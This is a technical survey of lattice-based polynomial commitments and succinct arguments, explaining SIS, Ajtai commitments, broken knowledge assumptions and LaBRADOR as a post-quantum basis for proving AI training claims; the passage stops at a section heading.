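# Lattice-based polynomial commitments and succinct arguments as a post-quantum basis for verifying AI training claims

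## Succinct proofs, polynomial commitments and the lattice problem behind them

A succinct argument, or SNARK, is a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. A prover produces the proof, and a verifier checks it with far less computation than repeating the work would take. Cryptographers call it an "argument" because convincing proofs of false statements exist, but finding one would take more computing power than any cheater has. How much power it would take depends on the mathematical problem the argument relies on. The shortest succinct arguments use elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break them. Arguments that use only hash functions should resist quantum computers, but they are longer. A newer family uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and is meant to give proofs that are both short and safe against quantum computers.

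One proposed use is checking developers' claims about how they trained AI models. A developer might claim that it trained a model by running a specified program on specified data, using a specified amount of computing. A regulator would like evidence but cannot repeat the run, and may have no right to see the data or the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes verifiable claims of this kind as the longer-term goal of research on proofs of training.

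### What a proof of training would prove

*ZKBoost* (2026), which deals with models built from decision trees, gives a compact definition of a proof of training. For a fixed training algorithm Train, the developer publishes commitments to a dataset D and a model M, then proves that M = Train(D). A commitment is a short value that locks data in place without revealing them. The witness is the data that make the statement true, here D, M and every intermediate value of the training run. Knowledge soundness guarantees that whoever makes an accepted proof actually holds such a witness. Zero knowledge, an optional property, means that the proof reveals nothing about D or M beyond the truth of the statement.

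*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how this would work for language models. The trainer commits to the training examples and the starting weights, then draws each batch by a rule that the verifier can check. For each step, the trainer proves that the loss, gradients and optimizer update follow the agreed program. Each proof includes hashes of the model's state before and after the step, which link the steps into a chain. The trainer then folds the chain into one proof.

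Such a proof ties the model to the committed dataset but cannot show that the data is genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes from its threat model a provider who forges the committed data.

The other problem is proving time. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite about 15 minutes of proving per training iteration for Kaizen, a 2024 system, on VGG-11, an image network far smaller than a language model. At that rate, a run of 100,000 iterations would need almost three years of proving. They therefore prove a weaker claim, about the finished model's loss on test data. The trainer commits to the final weights before the auditor picks the test sequences, then proves the committed model's loss on them. For the operations they measured, proving took 41–59 seconds on models of 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds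 at 13 billion, with verification in under half a second. The proof doesn't show which data or how much computing went into the model. But like a full proof of training, it first needs a binding commitment to a very large table of numbers.

### From a program to equations

A succinct argument starts from equations, and the standard format is R1CS, a list of equations with one multiplication each. Take the smallest possible training step. A model has a single weight w and predicts w·x for an input x, while the correct answer is y. One step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 1, takes three lines:

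```
u  = w · x
g  = (u − y) · x
w' = w − g
```

With w = 3, x = 2 and y = 5, this gives u = 6, g = 2 and a new weight w' = 1. (The step overshoots badly. The proof does not care, since it certifies only the arithmetic.) Now put every value into one vector, z = (1, x, y, w, u, g, w') = (1, 2, 5, 3, 6, 2, 1), and write each line as a product:

```
w       × x = u
(u − y) × x = g
(w − g) × 1 = w'
```

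Every factor is a weighted sum of entries of z, so three public matrices A, B and C encode the program. The developer's claim becomes Az ∘ Bz = Cz, where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Here Az = (3, 1, 1), Bz = (2, 2, 1) and Cz = (6, 2, 1), so the equation holds.

Real systems do this arithmetic in a finite field, usually the integers modulo a large prime, so decimals must be represented as integers. Liang and colleagues round the weights to integers at a fixed scale. For functions that are hard to compute this way, such as exponentials, they look up the results in public tables.

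### From equations to polynomials

Checking billions of equations one at a time would amount to repeating the training run. Polynomials help because one wrong value changes a polynomial almost everywhere, so a check at a single random point will nearly always catch it.

Number the equations 1, 2 and 3, and draw a polynomial a through the left factors (3, 1, 1), b through the right factors (2, 2, 1) and c through the results (6, 2, 1):

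```
a(X) = X² − 5X + 7
b(X) = (−X² + 3X + 2) / 2
c(X) = (3X² − 17X + 26) / 2
```

All three equations hold exactly when a·b − c is zero at X = 1, 2 and 3, or equivalently when (X−1)(X−2)(X−3) divides it. It does, and the quotient is h(X) = 1 − X/2. The verifier picks a random point, say 10, and asks for four values: a(10) = 57, b(10) = −34, c(10) = 78 and h(10) = −4. The verifier then compares 57 × (−34) − 78 with 9 × 8 × 7 × (−4), and both equal −2016.

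If the prover had claimed w' = 2 instead, no h would make the two sides the same polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree at most 4 agree at no more than four points. For n equations, the standard textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) bounds the chance that the two sides of a false claim agree at a random point by 2n divided by the size of the field. For a million equations over a field of about 2^128 elements, that chance is at most roughly one in 2^107.

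A further check must show that a, b and c all come from the same z. Many recent systems do such checks with the sum-check protocol, which proves the sum of a many-variable polynomial over all inputs made of zeros and ones. In each round, the prover sends a one-variable polynomial in which the other remaining variables are already summed out. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then replaces that variable with a random number. After twenty rounds, checking a sum with a million terms is reduced to checking the value of the original polynomial at one random point. This is attractive in practice because the prover commits to only one polynomial, compared with eleven in the plain version of the approach based on one-variable polynomials that Thaler describes. A later survey, *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025), argues that the fastest provers all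 depend on using this protocol well.

### Polynomial commitments and Fiat–Shamir

The check at X = 10 works only if the prover doesn't know the point in advance. A prover who does can cheat by choosing four numbers that satisfy one equation. Sending the full polynomials beforehand would prevent this, but they are as long as the computation.

In a polynomial commitment scheme, the prover sends a short value that fixes a polynomial. The verifier then picks a point, and the prover returns the polynomial's value there, along with an evaluation proof that this value is correct. The most important property is binding, which means the prover cannot open the commitment to a different polynomial.

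The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes the remaining interaction between the prover and the verifier. The prover feeds everything sent so far into a hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable fingerprint, and uses the output as the random point. Anyone can recompute the hash later, so a regulator can check the proof today and a court can check the same file in five years. However, a cheating prover can now make repeated attempts in private, changing the commitment slightly and hashing again until the output is a point that lets the false claim pass. A one-in-a-million chance of fooling the verifier might be acceptable in a live exchange, but it gives no protection against someone who can compute millions of hashes a second, so designers aim for chances around 2^−100 or lower.

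The proof also needs knowledge soundness. A commitment is much shorter than the data, so a great many datasets share any given commitment, and proving that some matching dataset exists establishes almost nothing. The proof must show that the prover holds one. Cryptographers make this precise with an extractor, an algorithm that can run and rewind a successful prover to obtain a valid witness.

Thaler treats nearly all modern succinct arguments as a protocol about polynomials combined with a polynomial commitment, followed by the Fiat–Shamir transformation. The polynomial protocol is secure no matter what computer a cheating prover uses, so whether the whole argument can withstand a quantum computer depends on the commitment. A designer can replace an elliptic-curve commitment with another kind and keep most of the rest.

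### Three foundations for the commitment

Elliptic curves give the smallest proofs. In the KZG scheme, someone picks a secret number τ, publishes disguised versions of its powers, and destroys τ. A commitment to f is a disguised version of f(τ), and both the commitment and the evaluation proof have constant size. Anyone who kept τ could forge evaluation proofs, so users have to trust the setup. Groth16, the most compact argument of this general type, consists of three elements of an elliptic-curve group. Other elliptic-curve schemes, such as Bulletproofs and Dory, have a transparent setup, meaning that their public parameters come from public randomness and hide no secret. Their proofs grow with the logarithm of the polynomial's length. All of these schemes assume that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, but a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could compute them quickly. An attacker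 with one could work out KZG's τ from the published parameters and use it to forge evaluation proofs.

Hash-based proofs (STARKs and their relatives) make the weakest assumptions. The prover evaluates the polynomial at many points and puts the values in a Merkle tree, hashing every value and then hashing the hashes in pairs until one is left. This last hash, the root, is the commitment. To reveal one value out of a million, the prover sends it with the twenty neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root, which take up 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. Proofs are much larger than this because the prover must open many positions to give the verifier evidence that the values come from a low-degree polynomial and aren't arbitrary. For a polynomial with 2^20 coefficients, Nguyen's 2024 talk *Towards Fast Verification* lists proofs of 388 KB for the hash-based scheme FRI, 1,004 KB for Ligero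 and 9.7 MB for Brakedown. Thaler reports that one setting of FRI makes the prover about eight times faster but the proofs about four times larger.

A quantum computer's only advantage against hashes is Grover's algorithm, which speeds up brute-force search. The security firm zkSecurity notes that longer hashes are enough to compensate, but that the systems in use had not yet switched to them. There is a separate question about how secure the smaller hash-based proofs are, since some of them rely on heuristics.

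Lattices are supposed to be the middle ground between hash functions and elliptic curves. *LaBRADOR*, by Beullens and Seiler, argues that accepting a stronger assumption than a good hash function should bring smaller proofs. One reason to expect this is that adding two lattice commitments, like adding two elliptic-curve commitments, gives a commitment to the sum, so a prover can merge many openings into one. Merkle trees lack this property. Yet for years lattices did not deliver the expected reduction in proof size. Thaler's textbook, which covers lattice versions of Bulletproofs in a single paragraph, says their proofs were significantly larger than those of the elliptic-curve originals.

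A lattice argument that uses Fiat–Shamir rests on a stronger assumption than a hash-based proof because its security depends on both a good hash function and the hardness of a lattice problem. A better algorithm for the lattice problem would make its proofs forgeable but would not affect hash-based proofs. The benefit of smaller proofs has to justify this added risk.

### The lattice problem and the Ajtai commitment

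A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. Given a random matrix A with entries modulo q, the short integer solution problem (SIS) is to find a nonzero vector x of whole numbers such that Ax = 0 modulo q and the norm of x is at most some bound β. This A is unrelated to the R1CS matrix A. The norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Without the bound, school algebra is enough to solve the problem. The whole-number vectors that satisfy Ax = 0 modulo q form a lattice, so solving SIS means finding a short nonzero vector in that lattice. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that anyone who can solve random instances of SIS can also solve the hardest instances of related short-vector problems, which gives some reassurance that a randomly chosen A will not happen to produce an easy instance.

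An Ajtai commitment to a short vector s is t = As modulo q. For example, if q = 97, A = (12, 45, 71, 30) and s = (1, 0, 1, 1), then As = 12 + 71 + 30 = 113, which reduces to t = 16. The matrix A can be generated from a public seed, so the setup is transparent. The length of t depends only on the number of rows in A, not on the length of s. This commitment is binding but not hiding; arnaucube's *Notes on Labrador, a lattice-based SNARK scheme* (2026) mention that appending a short random vector to the message would make it hiding too.

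To break the binding property, a cheater must find a second short vector with the same commitment. One exists at this toy size, since s' = (1, 1, −1, 1) gives 12 + 45 − 71 + 30 = 16. The difference between the two openings is s' − s = (0, 1, −2, 0), which solves SIS because 45 − 142 = −97, or zero modulo 97. Its norm is about 2.2. In general, if As = As', then A(s' − s) = 0, and if both openings have norm at most β, their difference has norm at most 2β. Anyone who can open a commitment in two ways can therefore solve SIS at twice the bound, so designers choose q and the size of A to make that infeasible.

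The bound directly affects security. If the toy scheme allowed only zeros and ones as entries, its sixteen possible messages would have sixteen different commitments, and a cheater could not open one commitment as two different messages. Allowing −1 as well makes the collision possible.

Plain SIS is slow when its matrices are large enough to be safe. Module-SIS replaces each number with a polynomial with d coefficients, multiplied under the rule X^d = −1, where d is called the ring degree. For d = 2, multiplying a0 + a1·X by s0 + s1·X gives (a0·s0 − a1·s1) + (a0·s1 + a1·s0)·X. Multiplying the vector (s0, s1) by a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a0, −a1) and (a1, a0) gives the same coefficients, so two numbers determine all four matrix entries. Beullens and Seiler use d = 64 and q near 2^32, so 64 numbers determine 4,096 entries. The module rank is the number of polynomials in the commitment, each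 of which takes 64 × 32 bits, or 256 bytes. The number of ordinary equations an attacker faces is the ring degree times the module rank. The attacker also knows the repeating pattern inside each block, so the scheme's security now depends on the assumption that this pattern doesn't help.

### Why the proof must also show that the witness is short

Everything above depends on s being short. Without that condition, (66, 0, 0, 0) also opens the toy commitment t = 16, because 12 × 66 = 792, which leaves 16 after division by 97. (For the norm, 66 counts as −31, the nearest equivalent to zero, which is still far too long.) A cheater can choose any three entries and solve for the fourth. A prover could then commit to one set of model weights and later open the commitment to another.

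A lattice argument therefore has to prove both that the witness satisfies the equations and that its norm is small, whereas arguments built on the other two foundations have to prove only the first. The prover could show that the norm is small by sending the whole witness, but then the proof would not be succinct.

An honest prover's data are usually not short, because a coefficient can be any number modulo q. The prover therefore first splits each coefficient into small digits. For example, 66 is 1000010 in binary, so it enters the commitment as seven entries, each 0 or 1. Larger digits mean fewer entries but a larger norm. zkSecurity attributes much of the complexity of Greyhound, a later lattice commitment, to vectors that are not short.

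The additive property that makes lattices attractive makes this even harder. In the toy scheme, (0, 1, 1, 0) has the commitment 19. Its sum with s is (1, 1, 2, 1), which has the commitment 35 = 16 + 19. The norms of s and (0, 1, 1, 0) are about 1.7 and 1.4, but the norm of their sum is about 2.6. A prover who merges thousands of openings gets a vector much longer than any of them, and the parameters must allow for that length. They must also allow for slack in the proof of shortness, which typically guarantees a somewhat weaker bound than the honest witness meets. LaBRADOR gets its guarantee from a random projection that shrinks the witness to 256 numbers and preserves its length up to a known factor.

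## The early lattice commitments and an assumption that was broken

An Ajtai commitment is short, but the matrix A used to compute it needs more columns as the committed data grow. The verifier in the lattice versions of Bulletproofs has to process the whole matrix, as Nguyen points out, so the work of checking a proof about a training run would grow in proportion to the size of the run. Other lattice SNARKs avoided this by giving one designated verifier a secret key, so no one else could check the proofs.

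*Lattice-Based SNARKs* (Albrecht, Cini and colleagues, 2022) proposed a lattice SNARK without either drawback. Anyone could check its proofs, and after one-off preprocessing the checking time grew only logarithmically with the statement's size. The design relied on two new assumptions, and other cryptographers undermined one of them within two years.

### Published hints in place of a long computation

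The scheme adapts an elliptic-curve design to lattices. A trusted party chooses a random vector a and a trapdoor, secret information that makes it easy to find short vectors whose product with a is any desired value. The party also picks a random value vi for each position i in the data. It publishes a, all the v's and a hint for every pair of different positions i and j. Each hint is a short vector whose product with a equals vi/vj modulo q.

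The commitment to a short data vector x is c = v1·x1 + v2·x2 + …, modulo q. Suppose the prover wants to show that a weighted sum f1·x1 + f2·x2 + … equals y. The prover combines the hints into one short vector u, and the verifier checks that u is short and that

```
a·u = (f1/v1 + f2/v2 + …)·c − y   (mod q)
```

Multiplying the bracket by c shows why this works. The terms with matching positions add up to y. The mixed terms are multiples of the fractions vi/vj, and the prover has a hint for each fraction.

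A toy example uses numbers instead of polynomials, with q = 97, a = (12, 45, 71, 30), v = (5, 7) and the data x = (1, 2), so c = 5 + 14 = 19. Modulo 97, v1/v2 is 70 and v2/v1 is 79. The published hints are (−1, −1, 0, 1), whose product with a is −27 ≡ 70, and (1, 0, 0, −1), whose product with a is −18 ≡ 79. To prove that x1 + x2 = 3, the prover adds the first hint to twice the second and gets u = (1, −1, 0, −1). The verifier computes the bracket, 1/5 + 1/7 ≡ 39 + 14 = 53, and checks that 53 × 19 − 3 ≡ 34 matches a·u = −63 ≡ 34. The bracket depends on the question but not on the data, so the verifier can compute it before any proof arrives.

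A prover who wanted to claim a total of 4 would need a short vector whose product with a is 33. Subtracting it from u would leave a short vector whose product with a is 1. The k-R-ISIS (k-ring inhomogeneous short integer solution) assumption is that nobody can find such a vector, even given all the hints. Finding one is easy at toy size, where (1, 1, 1, −1) works. Anyone who kept the trapdoor could find one at full size, so users have to trust the setup.

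An elliptic-curve commitment of this kind supports only weighted sums. The lattice commitment c is a ring element that the verifier can square, so the scheme also handles equations with multiplications, including R1CS.

### What the knowledge assumption adds

The k-R-ISIS assumption gives binding, which alone is too weak for a SNARK. *Lattice-Based Functional Commitments* (Wu, 2024), a talk on joint work with Hoeteck Wee, gives the example of a function that returns 0 whatever the data are. Binding prevents a cheater from opening one commitment to both 0 and 1, but not from making a malformed commitment and opening it only to 1, which no data could produce. A developer who could do this might pass an audit with no dataset behind the commitment.

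Ruling this out requires an extractor, but Gentry and Wichs proved that the usual kind of security proof cannot derive the soundness of a SNARK from a falsifiable assumption. An assumption is falsifiable if an attacker could refute it in front of a referee, as an attacker could refute SIS by handing over a short vector. Many designers get around this obstacle by using Fiat–Shamir and treating the hash function as perfectly random in the proof. Albrecht and colleagues instead assumed that the extractor exists, which makes theirs a knowledge assumption.

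Their setup publishes a second random vector a′, a ring element t, and for each position i a short vector u′i with a′·u′i = vi·t. Along with the commitment c, the prover must now send a short vector u′ satisfying a′·u′ = c·t. An honest prover computes it as x1·u′1 + x2·u′2 + …. The knowledge version of k-R-ISIS then reads:

> For every efficient algorithm that outputs a value c and a short u′ with a′·u′ = c·t, there is an efficient extractor that outputs a short x with v·x = c.

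The intuition comes from the choice of t, whose multiples are too numerous to list but make up a negligible fraction of the ring. A random short vector therefore almost never gives a multiple of t when multiplied by a′. Combining the hints seems to be the only way to find a short vector that does, and whoever combines them knows the coefficients x.

As a result, the prover never has to wait for a challenge, so the proof is non-interactive from the start. The verifier checks an algebraic equation and a length, both of which the scheme can itself prove. One proof can therefore certify another without having to prove a hash computation, and a long chain of training-step proofs needs this kind of merging.

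Albrecht and colleagues proved that some members of the k-R-ISIS family are as hard as the ring version of SIS, but none of those proofs covered the case their scheme uses. They looked for attacks themselves and found no structural weakness, and they asked others to confirm or invalidate the assumptions.

### How the hints undid the assumption

In 2023 Wee and Wu, in *Lattice-Based Functional Commitments*, the paper behind part of Wu's talk, used the published hints to attack the assumption. Their attack uses an integer version of the assumption, with matrices in place of polynomials. The setup publishes matrices A, D and T and a matrix Z of short hints, with AZ = DT. The matrix D has more rows than columns, so vectors of the form Dc are rare, just as multiples of t are in the ring. The assumption is that if a prover produces a short v with Av = Dc, an extractor can find a short x with v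 = Zx.

The attacker splits c into binary digits, which makes every valid pair (v, c) a short vector in a certain lattice. Each published hint, together with the digits of the matching column of T, gives one such vector. With enough hints, these vectors span the whole space. The attacker then solves the equation by ordinary algebra, ignoring length, and writes the resulting long solution as a combination of these short vectors with fractional coefficients. Next, the attacker rounds the coefficients to whole numbers and subtracts the rounded combination from the long solution. The resulting vector still solves the equation, and it is short because its coefficients are at most one half in size.

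This can happen even in two dimensions. Suppose the equation is 12x + 45y = 0 modulo 97 and the published short solutions are (11, 10) and (17, −11). Algebra gives the long solution (69, 1), which equals 8/3 times the first plus 7/3 times the second. Rounding these coefficients to 3 and 2 and subtracting the resulting combination from (69, 1) leaves (2, −7). This solves the equation, since 24 − 315 = −291 = −3 × 97, and it is shorter than either published vector. Yet no whole-number combination of the two produces it, because the coefficients would have to be −1/3 and 1/3.

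At real sizes there are many more hints, and suitable whole-number coefficients may exist. Finding them means finding a short x with Tx = c. This is the inhomogeneous SIS problem, the variant of SIS with a given right-hand side. An extractor that always succeeded would therefore solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If it is hard, no such extractor exists and the knowledge assumption is false.

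Wee and Wu call the attack heuristic because it relies on the published vectors spanning the space. Martin Albrecht, one of the designers of the original assumption, implemented the attack on the integer version. If inhomogeneous SIS is hard, the attack directly defeats extraction for a variant of the 2022 commitment restricted to weighted sums. The SNARK uses quadratic functions, and Wu lists extending the attack to its soundness as an open question. The attack also doesn't break the commitment's ordinary binding. Nobody has shown how to forge a proof in the full 2022 system, but the argument that its proofs demonstrate knowledge depends on the broken assumption, so an auditor would have no good reason to rely on them.

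The attack does not help break plain SIS, because it needs short vectors to round against. The trusted party had produced those vectors with a trapdoor, but an attacker on plain SIS gets only a random matrix.

### A quantum attack on a related assumption

*Quantum Oblivious LWE Sampling and Insecurity of Standard Model Lattice-Based SNARKs* (Debris-Alazard, Fallahpour and Stehlé, 2024) attacked a different knowledge assumption, behind a separate group of lattice SNARKs published between 2018 and 2023. In these systems, the setup supplies a list of encrypted values, and the prover returns an encrypted combination of them. The designers assumed that the only way to make a new valid ciphertext is to combine the supplied ones.

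The assumption depends on the learning with errors problem (LWE), a close relative of SIS. Given a random matrix A and a vector b = As + e, where the entries of e are small, the task is to find s. Only a tiny fraction of vectors have this form, so it seems plausible that the only way to produce one is to choose s and e first, and therefore to know s.

A quantum computer can produce a valid b without anyone choosing s. It prepares a superposition, a quantum state that holds all choices of s and e at once, each alongside its value of As + e. It then erases the part that holds s and measures the rest, which yields one random valid b. Recovering s from that b would mean solving LWE, so no extractor can do it if LWE is hard.

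The difficult step is erasing s. Computing s from As + e and subtracting it would require an LWE solver, and the whole argument fails if one exists. An earlier quantum algorithm avoided the solver by applying a measurement to each coordinate of As + e. Each measurement either gives one exact linear equation about s or reports failure, and enough successes determine s by ordinary elimination, all inside the superposition. Debris-Alazard and colleagues replaced this measurement with an optimal one, raising its success probability by a factor of q², and flipped the signs of some amplitudes in the starting state. Together, these changes make the running time grow with the number of digits of q rather than with q itself, which matters because many of the targeted SNARKs use an exponentially large q.

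The result invalidates the published security analyses of those SNARKs against quantum attackers. Debris-Alazard and colleagues stress that it does not break the constructions, and it may be possible to prove some of them secure another way. The attack requires LWE to be hard and does not weaken it. It also does not affect lattice schemes that get their extractor from Fiat–Shamir, the approach most later designers have taken.

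Each assumption held that an attacker must produce an object in a particular way, and each was broken when someone found another way. Knowledge assumptions like these are awkward to test because an attacker has to argue that no extractor exists, whereas an attacker on SIS can simply show a short vector.

### Back to SIS

Also in 2023, Wee and Wu's *Succinct Vector, Polynomial, and Functional Commitments from Lattices* kept the published hints but dropped the claim about knowledge. Its commitment c to a list of values satisfies one equation per position, c = Ai·vi + xi·ti, where the short vector vi is the opening of entry xi. Wee and Wu stack these equations into one system and publish a trapdoor for it, which the committer uses to sample c and all the openings together. Because c no longer has to be a small combination of published vectors, the committed values can be any numbers modulo q,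 whereas the 2022 scheme required short data.

Security rests on the basis-augmented SIS assumption (BASIS), under which SIS stays hard for each matrix Ai even if the attacker holds the trapdoor for the stacked system. If the matrices are random and independent, BASIS follows from plain SIS and gives a commitment that the prover can open one entry at a time. A polynomial commitment needs matrices that share a structure. Wee and Wu had no proof that this version of BASIS follows from SIS, though it is falsifiable.

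The size of the public parameters is a practical obstacle because it grows with the square of the polynomial's degree. At degree 2^20, they contain on the order of a trillion pieces. Fenzi, Moghaddas and Nguyen built an evaluation proof on a ring variant of BASIS, but it has the same problem, and its prover's running time is also quadratic.

*SLAP*, by Albrecht, Fenzi and colleagues, removed both the large parameters and the new assumption. Fenzi, Moghaddas and Nguyen had already shown that the structured assumption follows from Module-SIS for a commitment to two values. A SLAP prover therefore commits to the data in pairs, then to the resulting commitments in pairs, and so on up to a single root, as in a Merkle tree. Data with 2^20 entries need twenty levels, each with its own small set of parameters. A further proof shows that an attack is no easier with all twenty sets than with one.

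SLAP still needs a trusted setup, and its proofs are enormous, at 36.5 MB for degree 2^20. The size comes largely from the extractor. Each round of the evaluation proof lets the extractor recover only a longer vector than the honest prover used, and the modulus has to exceed the accumulated length. (Greyhound, a later scheme, has far smaller proofs.)

*Polynomial Commitments from Lattices* (Cini, Malavolta and colleagues, 2024) eliminated hints, which removed the need for a trusted setup. Its scheme also uses a tree, but the hash function at each node is an ordinary Ajtai commitment to the digits of the values below. The public parameters are random matrices with no trapdoor, and the commitment's security rests on Module-SIS.

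The evaluation proof splits the data into two halves, f0 and f1. The prover reveals a short opening of the top of the tree. The verifier checks it and replies with two random bits. If both bits are 1, the two sides continue with f0 + f1, and if only one is 1, they continue with the corresponding half. Because the tree's commitments are additive, the verifier can compute the commitment to the folded data from the opening it just received. Each round halves the data and removes a level of the tree, until what remains is small enough for the prover to send.

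An extractor can reverse a round by getting answers to three challenges. The challenge (1, 1) yields f0 + f1, (0, 1) yields f1, and (1, 0) yields f0. Subtracting each of the last two answers from the first recovers both halves, along with their openings. But a cheater has a good chance of guessing a two-bit challenge, so this version has to fold many copies at once. Cini and colleagues estimate that its proofs would take tens of megabytes or more.

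The practical version draws challenges from an exponentially large set of short polynomials, so a single copy of the protocol is enough to make guessing a challenge infeasible. However, the extractor may recover a vector that is short only after it is multiplied by an extra factor. This factor grows so quickly each round that the practical version folds only twice. Its proofs therefore grow with the cube root of the degree instead of the logarithm.

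In the Crypto 2024 talk, Cini and colleagues report evaluation proofs of 91 KB at degree 2^15, 403 KB at 2^20 and 4.90 MB at 2^30. A version of their paper gives 120 KB, 501 KB and 5.17 MB for the same degrees. The figures here for the two earlier schemes also come from that version, in its comparison table.

| Scheme | Lattice assumption | Setup | Proof at degree 2^20 | Proof at degree 2^30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
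| Fenzi, Moghaddas and Nguyen | ring or power variant of BASIS | trusted | 3.4 MB | 8.3 MB |
| SLAP | Module-SIS | trusted | 36.5 MB | 767 MB |
| Cini and colleagues | Module-SIS | transparent | 403 KB | 4.90 MB |

It is less clear whether this beats hash-based proofs. Cini and colleagues compare their scheme with a version of FRI that has 1.4 MB proofs at degree 2^20 and a lower security level than their own. But the size of FRI's proofs depends heavily on its settings, so one version is not enough for a general comparison. The new scheme's proofs are about ten times larger than LaBRADOR's, although LaBRADOR's small proofs are slow to verify.

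### Rewinding a quantum prover

Even if no quantum computer can solve Module-SIS, a quantum prover might still cheat. The extractor that recovers f0 and f1 needs answers to three challenges from the same starting point. It can easily get these from an ordinary program by saving the program's state, sending one challenge, then restoring the state and sending another.

The extractor cannot keep a backup of a quantum prover's state, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Reading an answer is a measurement, which can disturb the state and leave the prover unable to answer again. A prover might therefore be able to answer any single challenge without the extractor ever collecting three answers. In that case the classical proof does not establish security against a quantum prover, however hard the lattice problem is.

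Cini and colleagues proved knowledge soundness against quantum provers for their scheme, and describe it as the first polynomial commitment with such a proof. They used an existing theorem on how to rewind protocols that fold data. The theorem requires, among other things, that the prover cannot detect whether someone has measured a valid final answer, so that the extractor can read the answer without detectably disturbing the prover. The Ajtai commitment meets this condition if LWE is hard, because it fixes the answer tightly enough. The proof therefore assumes LWE as well as SIS.

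The theorem's other condition caused trouble because the theorem's extractor asks independent random questions, while the extractor here needs related ones, such as (1, 1) followed by (0, 1). A prover that remembers earlier questions could detect the pattern and stop cooperating. A technique by Bitansky and colleagues solves this by simulating a prover with no memory of previous questions. Each answer is then nearly independent of what came before, so extraction succeeds.

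The proof covers the interactive protocol. Under Fiat–Shamir, a quantum cheater can also evaluate the hash function on a superposition of inputs, so the non-interactive version needs a further argument. The hardness of Module-SIS alone does not establish quantum knowledge soundness for later lattice schemes. Each scheme also needs a proof that its extractor works on a quantum prover.

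## LaBRADOR: compact proofs with linear verification time

LaBRADOR (Lattice-Based Recursively Amortized Demonstration Of R1CS), which Beullens and Seiler presented at CRYPTO 2023, was the first lattice system with shorter proofs than the hash-based systems of its day. It relies on the Module-SIS assumption, has a transparent setup and proves an R1CS with 2^20 equations in 58 KB. A year earlier, Nguyen and Seiler's system in *Practical Sublinear Proofs for R1CS from Lattices* needed 5.22 MB for the same number of equations, though over a larger field. LaBRADOR's weakness is that verification time grows in proportion to the size of the statement, so a regulator checking a large computation would receive a small proof that takes a long time to verify.

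### Why folding made lattice proofs long

Like the tree scheme of Cini and colleagues, Bulletproofs halves its witness in every round. It replaces the halves s0 and s1 with z = s0 + c·s1, where c is the verifier's random challenge.

The extractor has to reverse this process. Given answers z and z' to challenges c and c', it computes s1 = (z − z')/(c − c'). An elliptic-curve system can use any s1, but a lattice system needs a short one, and division modulo q doesn't preserve shortness. For example, 1 divided by 2 modulo 97 is 49, which is as far from zero as a number modulo 97 can be.

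Some designers limited the growth of the extracted vector by allowing only powers of X as challenges. Nguyen and Seiler calculate that it still grows by a factor of 12d³ per round, where d is the ring degree. For d = 64 this is about three million, so each round adds more than 21 bits to the length. Module-SIS must be hard for vectors of this length, so the modulus q must also grow. Even with the best choice of rounds, q needed several hundred bits, and typical proofs exceeded 100 MB. For d = 64, there are also only 128 powers of X, so a cheater could guess the challenge too easily, and repeating the protocol would not fix this.

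LaBRADOR also merges pieces of the witness using random challenges, but at every level the prover separately proves that the pieces are short. This stops the extractor's losses from multiplying.

### The principal relation

Instead of working on R1CS directly, LaBRADOR uses a more flexible kind of statement that Beullens and Seiler call the principal relation. The witness consists of r vectors s1, …, sr, each a list of n polynomials. They must satisfy any number of equations of the form

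```
Σ aij·⟨si, sj⟩ + Σ ⟨φi, si⟩ = b
```

and one bound on their total norm:

```
‖s1‖² + … + ‖sr‖² ≤ β²
```

The coefficients aij, φi and b are public. The dot product ⟨si, sj⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, a prover might claim to know two short vectors whose dot product is 1. The vectors s1 = (1, 0, 1, 1) and s2 = (0, 1, 1, 0) satisfy this claim, with a total squared norm of 3 + 2 = 5.

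Each level of the protocol turns one instance of this relation into another with a smaller witness. At the end, the witness is small enough for the prover to send.

### From R1CS to dot products

Suppose first that every value in the computation is a bit. Let w be the vector of all values, and let a, b and c be the vectors of left factors, right factors and results in the R1CS equations. The prover commits to all four vectors and must show that they contain only bits, that each result is the product of its factors, and that a, b and c are derived from w as the equations specify.

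For any integer a, a(a − 1) is zero if a is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. An integer vector x therefore contains only bits exactly when the sum of these products over its entries is zero. This sum is the dot product ⟨x, x − **1**⟩, where **1** is the all-ones vector. The norm bound keeps the sum below q, so if it is zero modulo q, it is also zero as an integer.

The same test covers multiplication. If a, b and c are bits, then ab = c exactly when a + b − 2c is also a bit. The false claims 1 × 1 = 0 and 1 × 0 = 1 give 2 and −1, so both fail. To link a, b and c to w, the verifier asks for random combinations of the linear equations modulo 2. The prover reports each total as an ordinary integer and proves it correct modulo q, and the verifier checks that it is even. If an equation is false, each combination has a one-half chance of revealing it, so the chance that 128 combinations all fail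 to reveal it is 2^−128.

Each polynomial has 64 of these bits as its coefficients, so the prover must express a dot product of coefficients as a polynomial equation. If X is replaced with 1/X in one of two polynomials before they are multiplied, the constant coefficient of the product is the dot product of their coefficients. For example, in a ring of degree 2, X² = −1, so 1/X = −X, and the product (a0 − a1·X)(b0 + b1·X) has the constant coefficient a0·b0 + a1·b1. LaBRADOR therefore allows equations that only have to hold in the constant coefficient.

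Writing every 64-bit multiplication as operations on bits would take many constraints, so Beullens and Seiler give a second reduction for arithmetic modulo 2^64 + 1. It represents each number by a polynomial with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 whose value at X = 2 is that number. For instance, X² − 1 represents 3, X² + 1 represents 5, and their product, X⁴ − 1, represents 15. In the ring, X^64 = −1, just as 2^64 equals −1 modulo 2^64 + 1.

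That modulus is not prime. Its smallest prime factor is 274,177, so one random check could miss an error with probability about 1 in 274,177. The protocol uses eight such checks. A prover can combine the two reductions in one proof, using bits for comparisons and table lookups and whole numbers for additions and multiplications. A training step needs both because rounding works on digits and matrix products are arithmetic.

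### Inner and outer commitments

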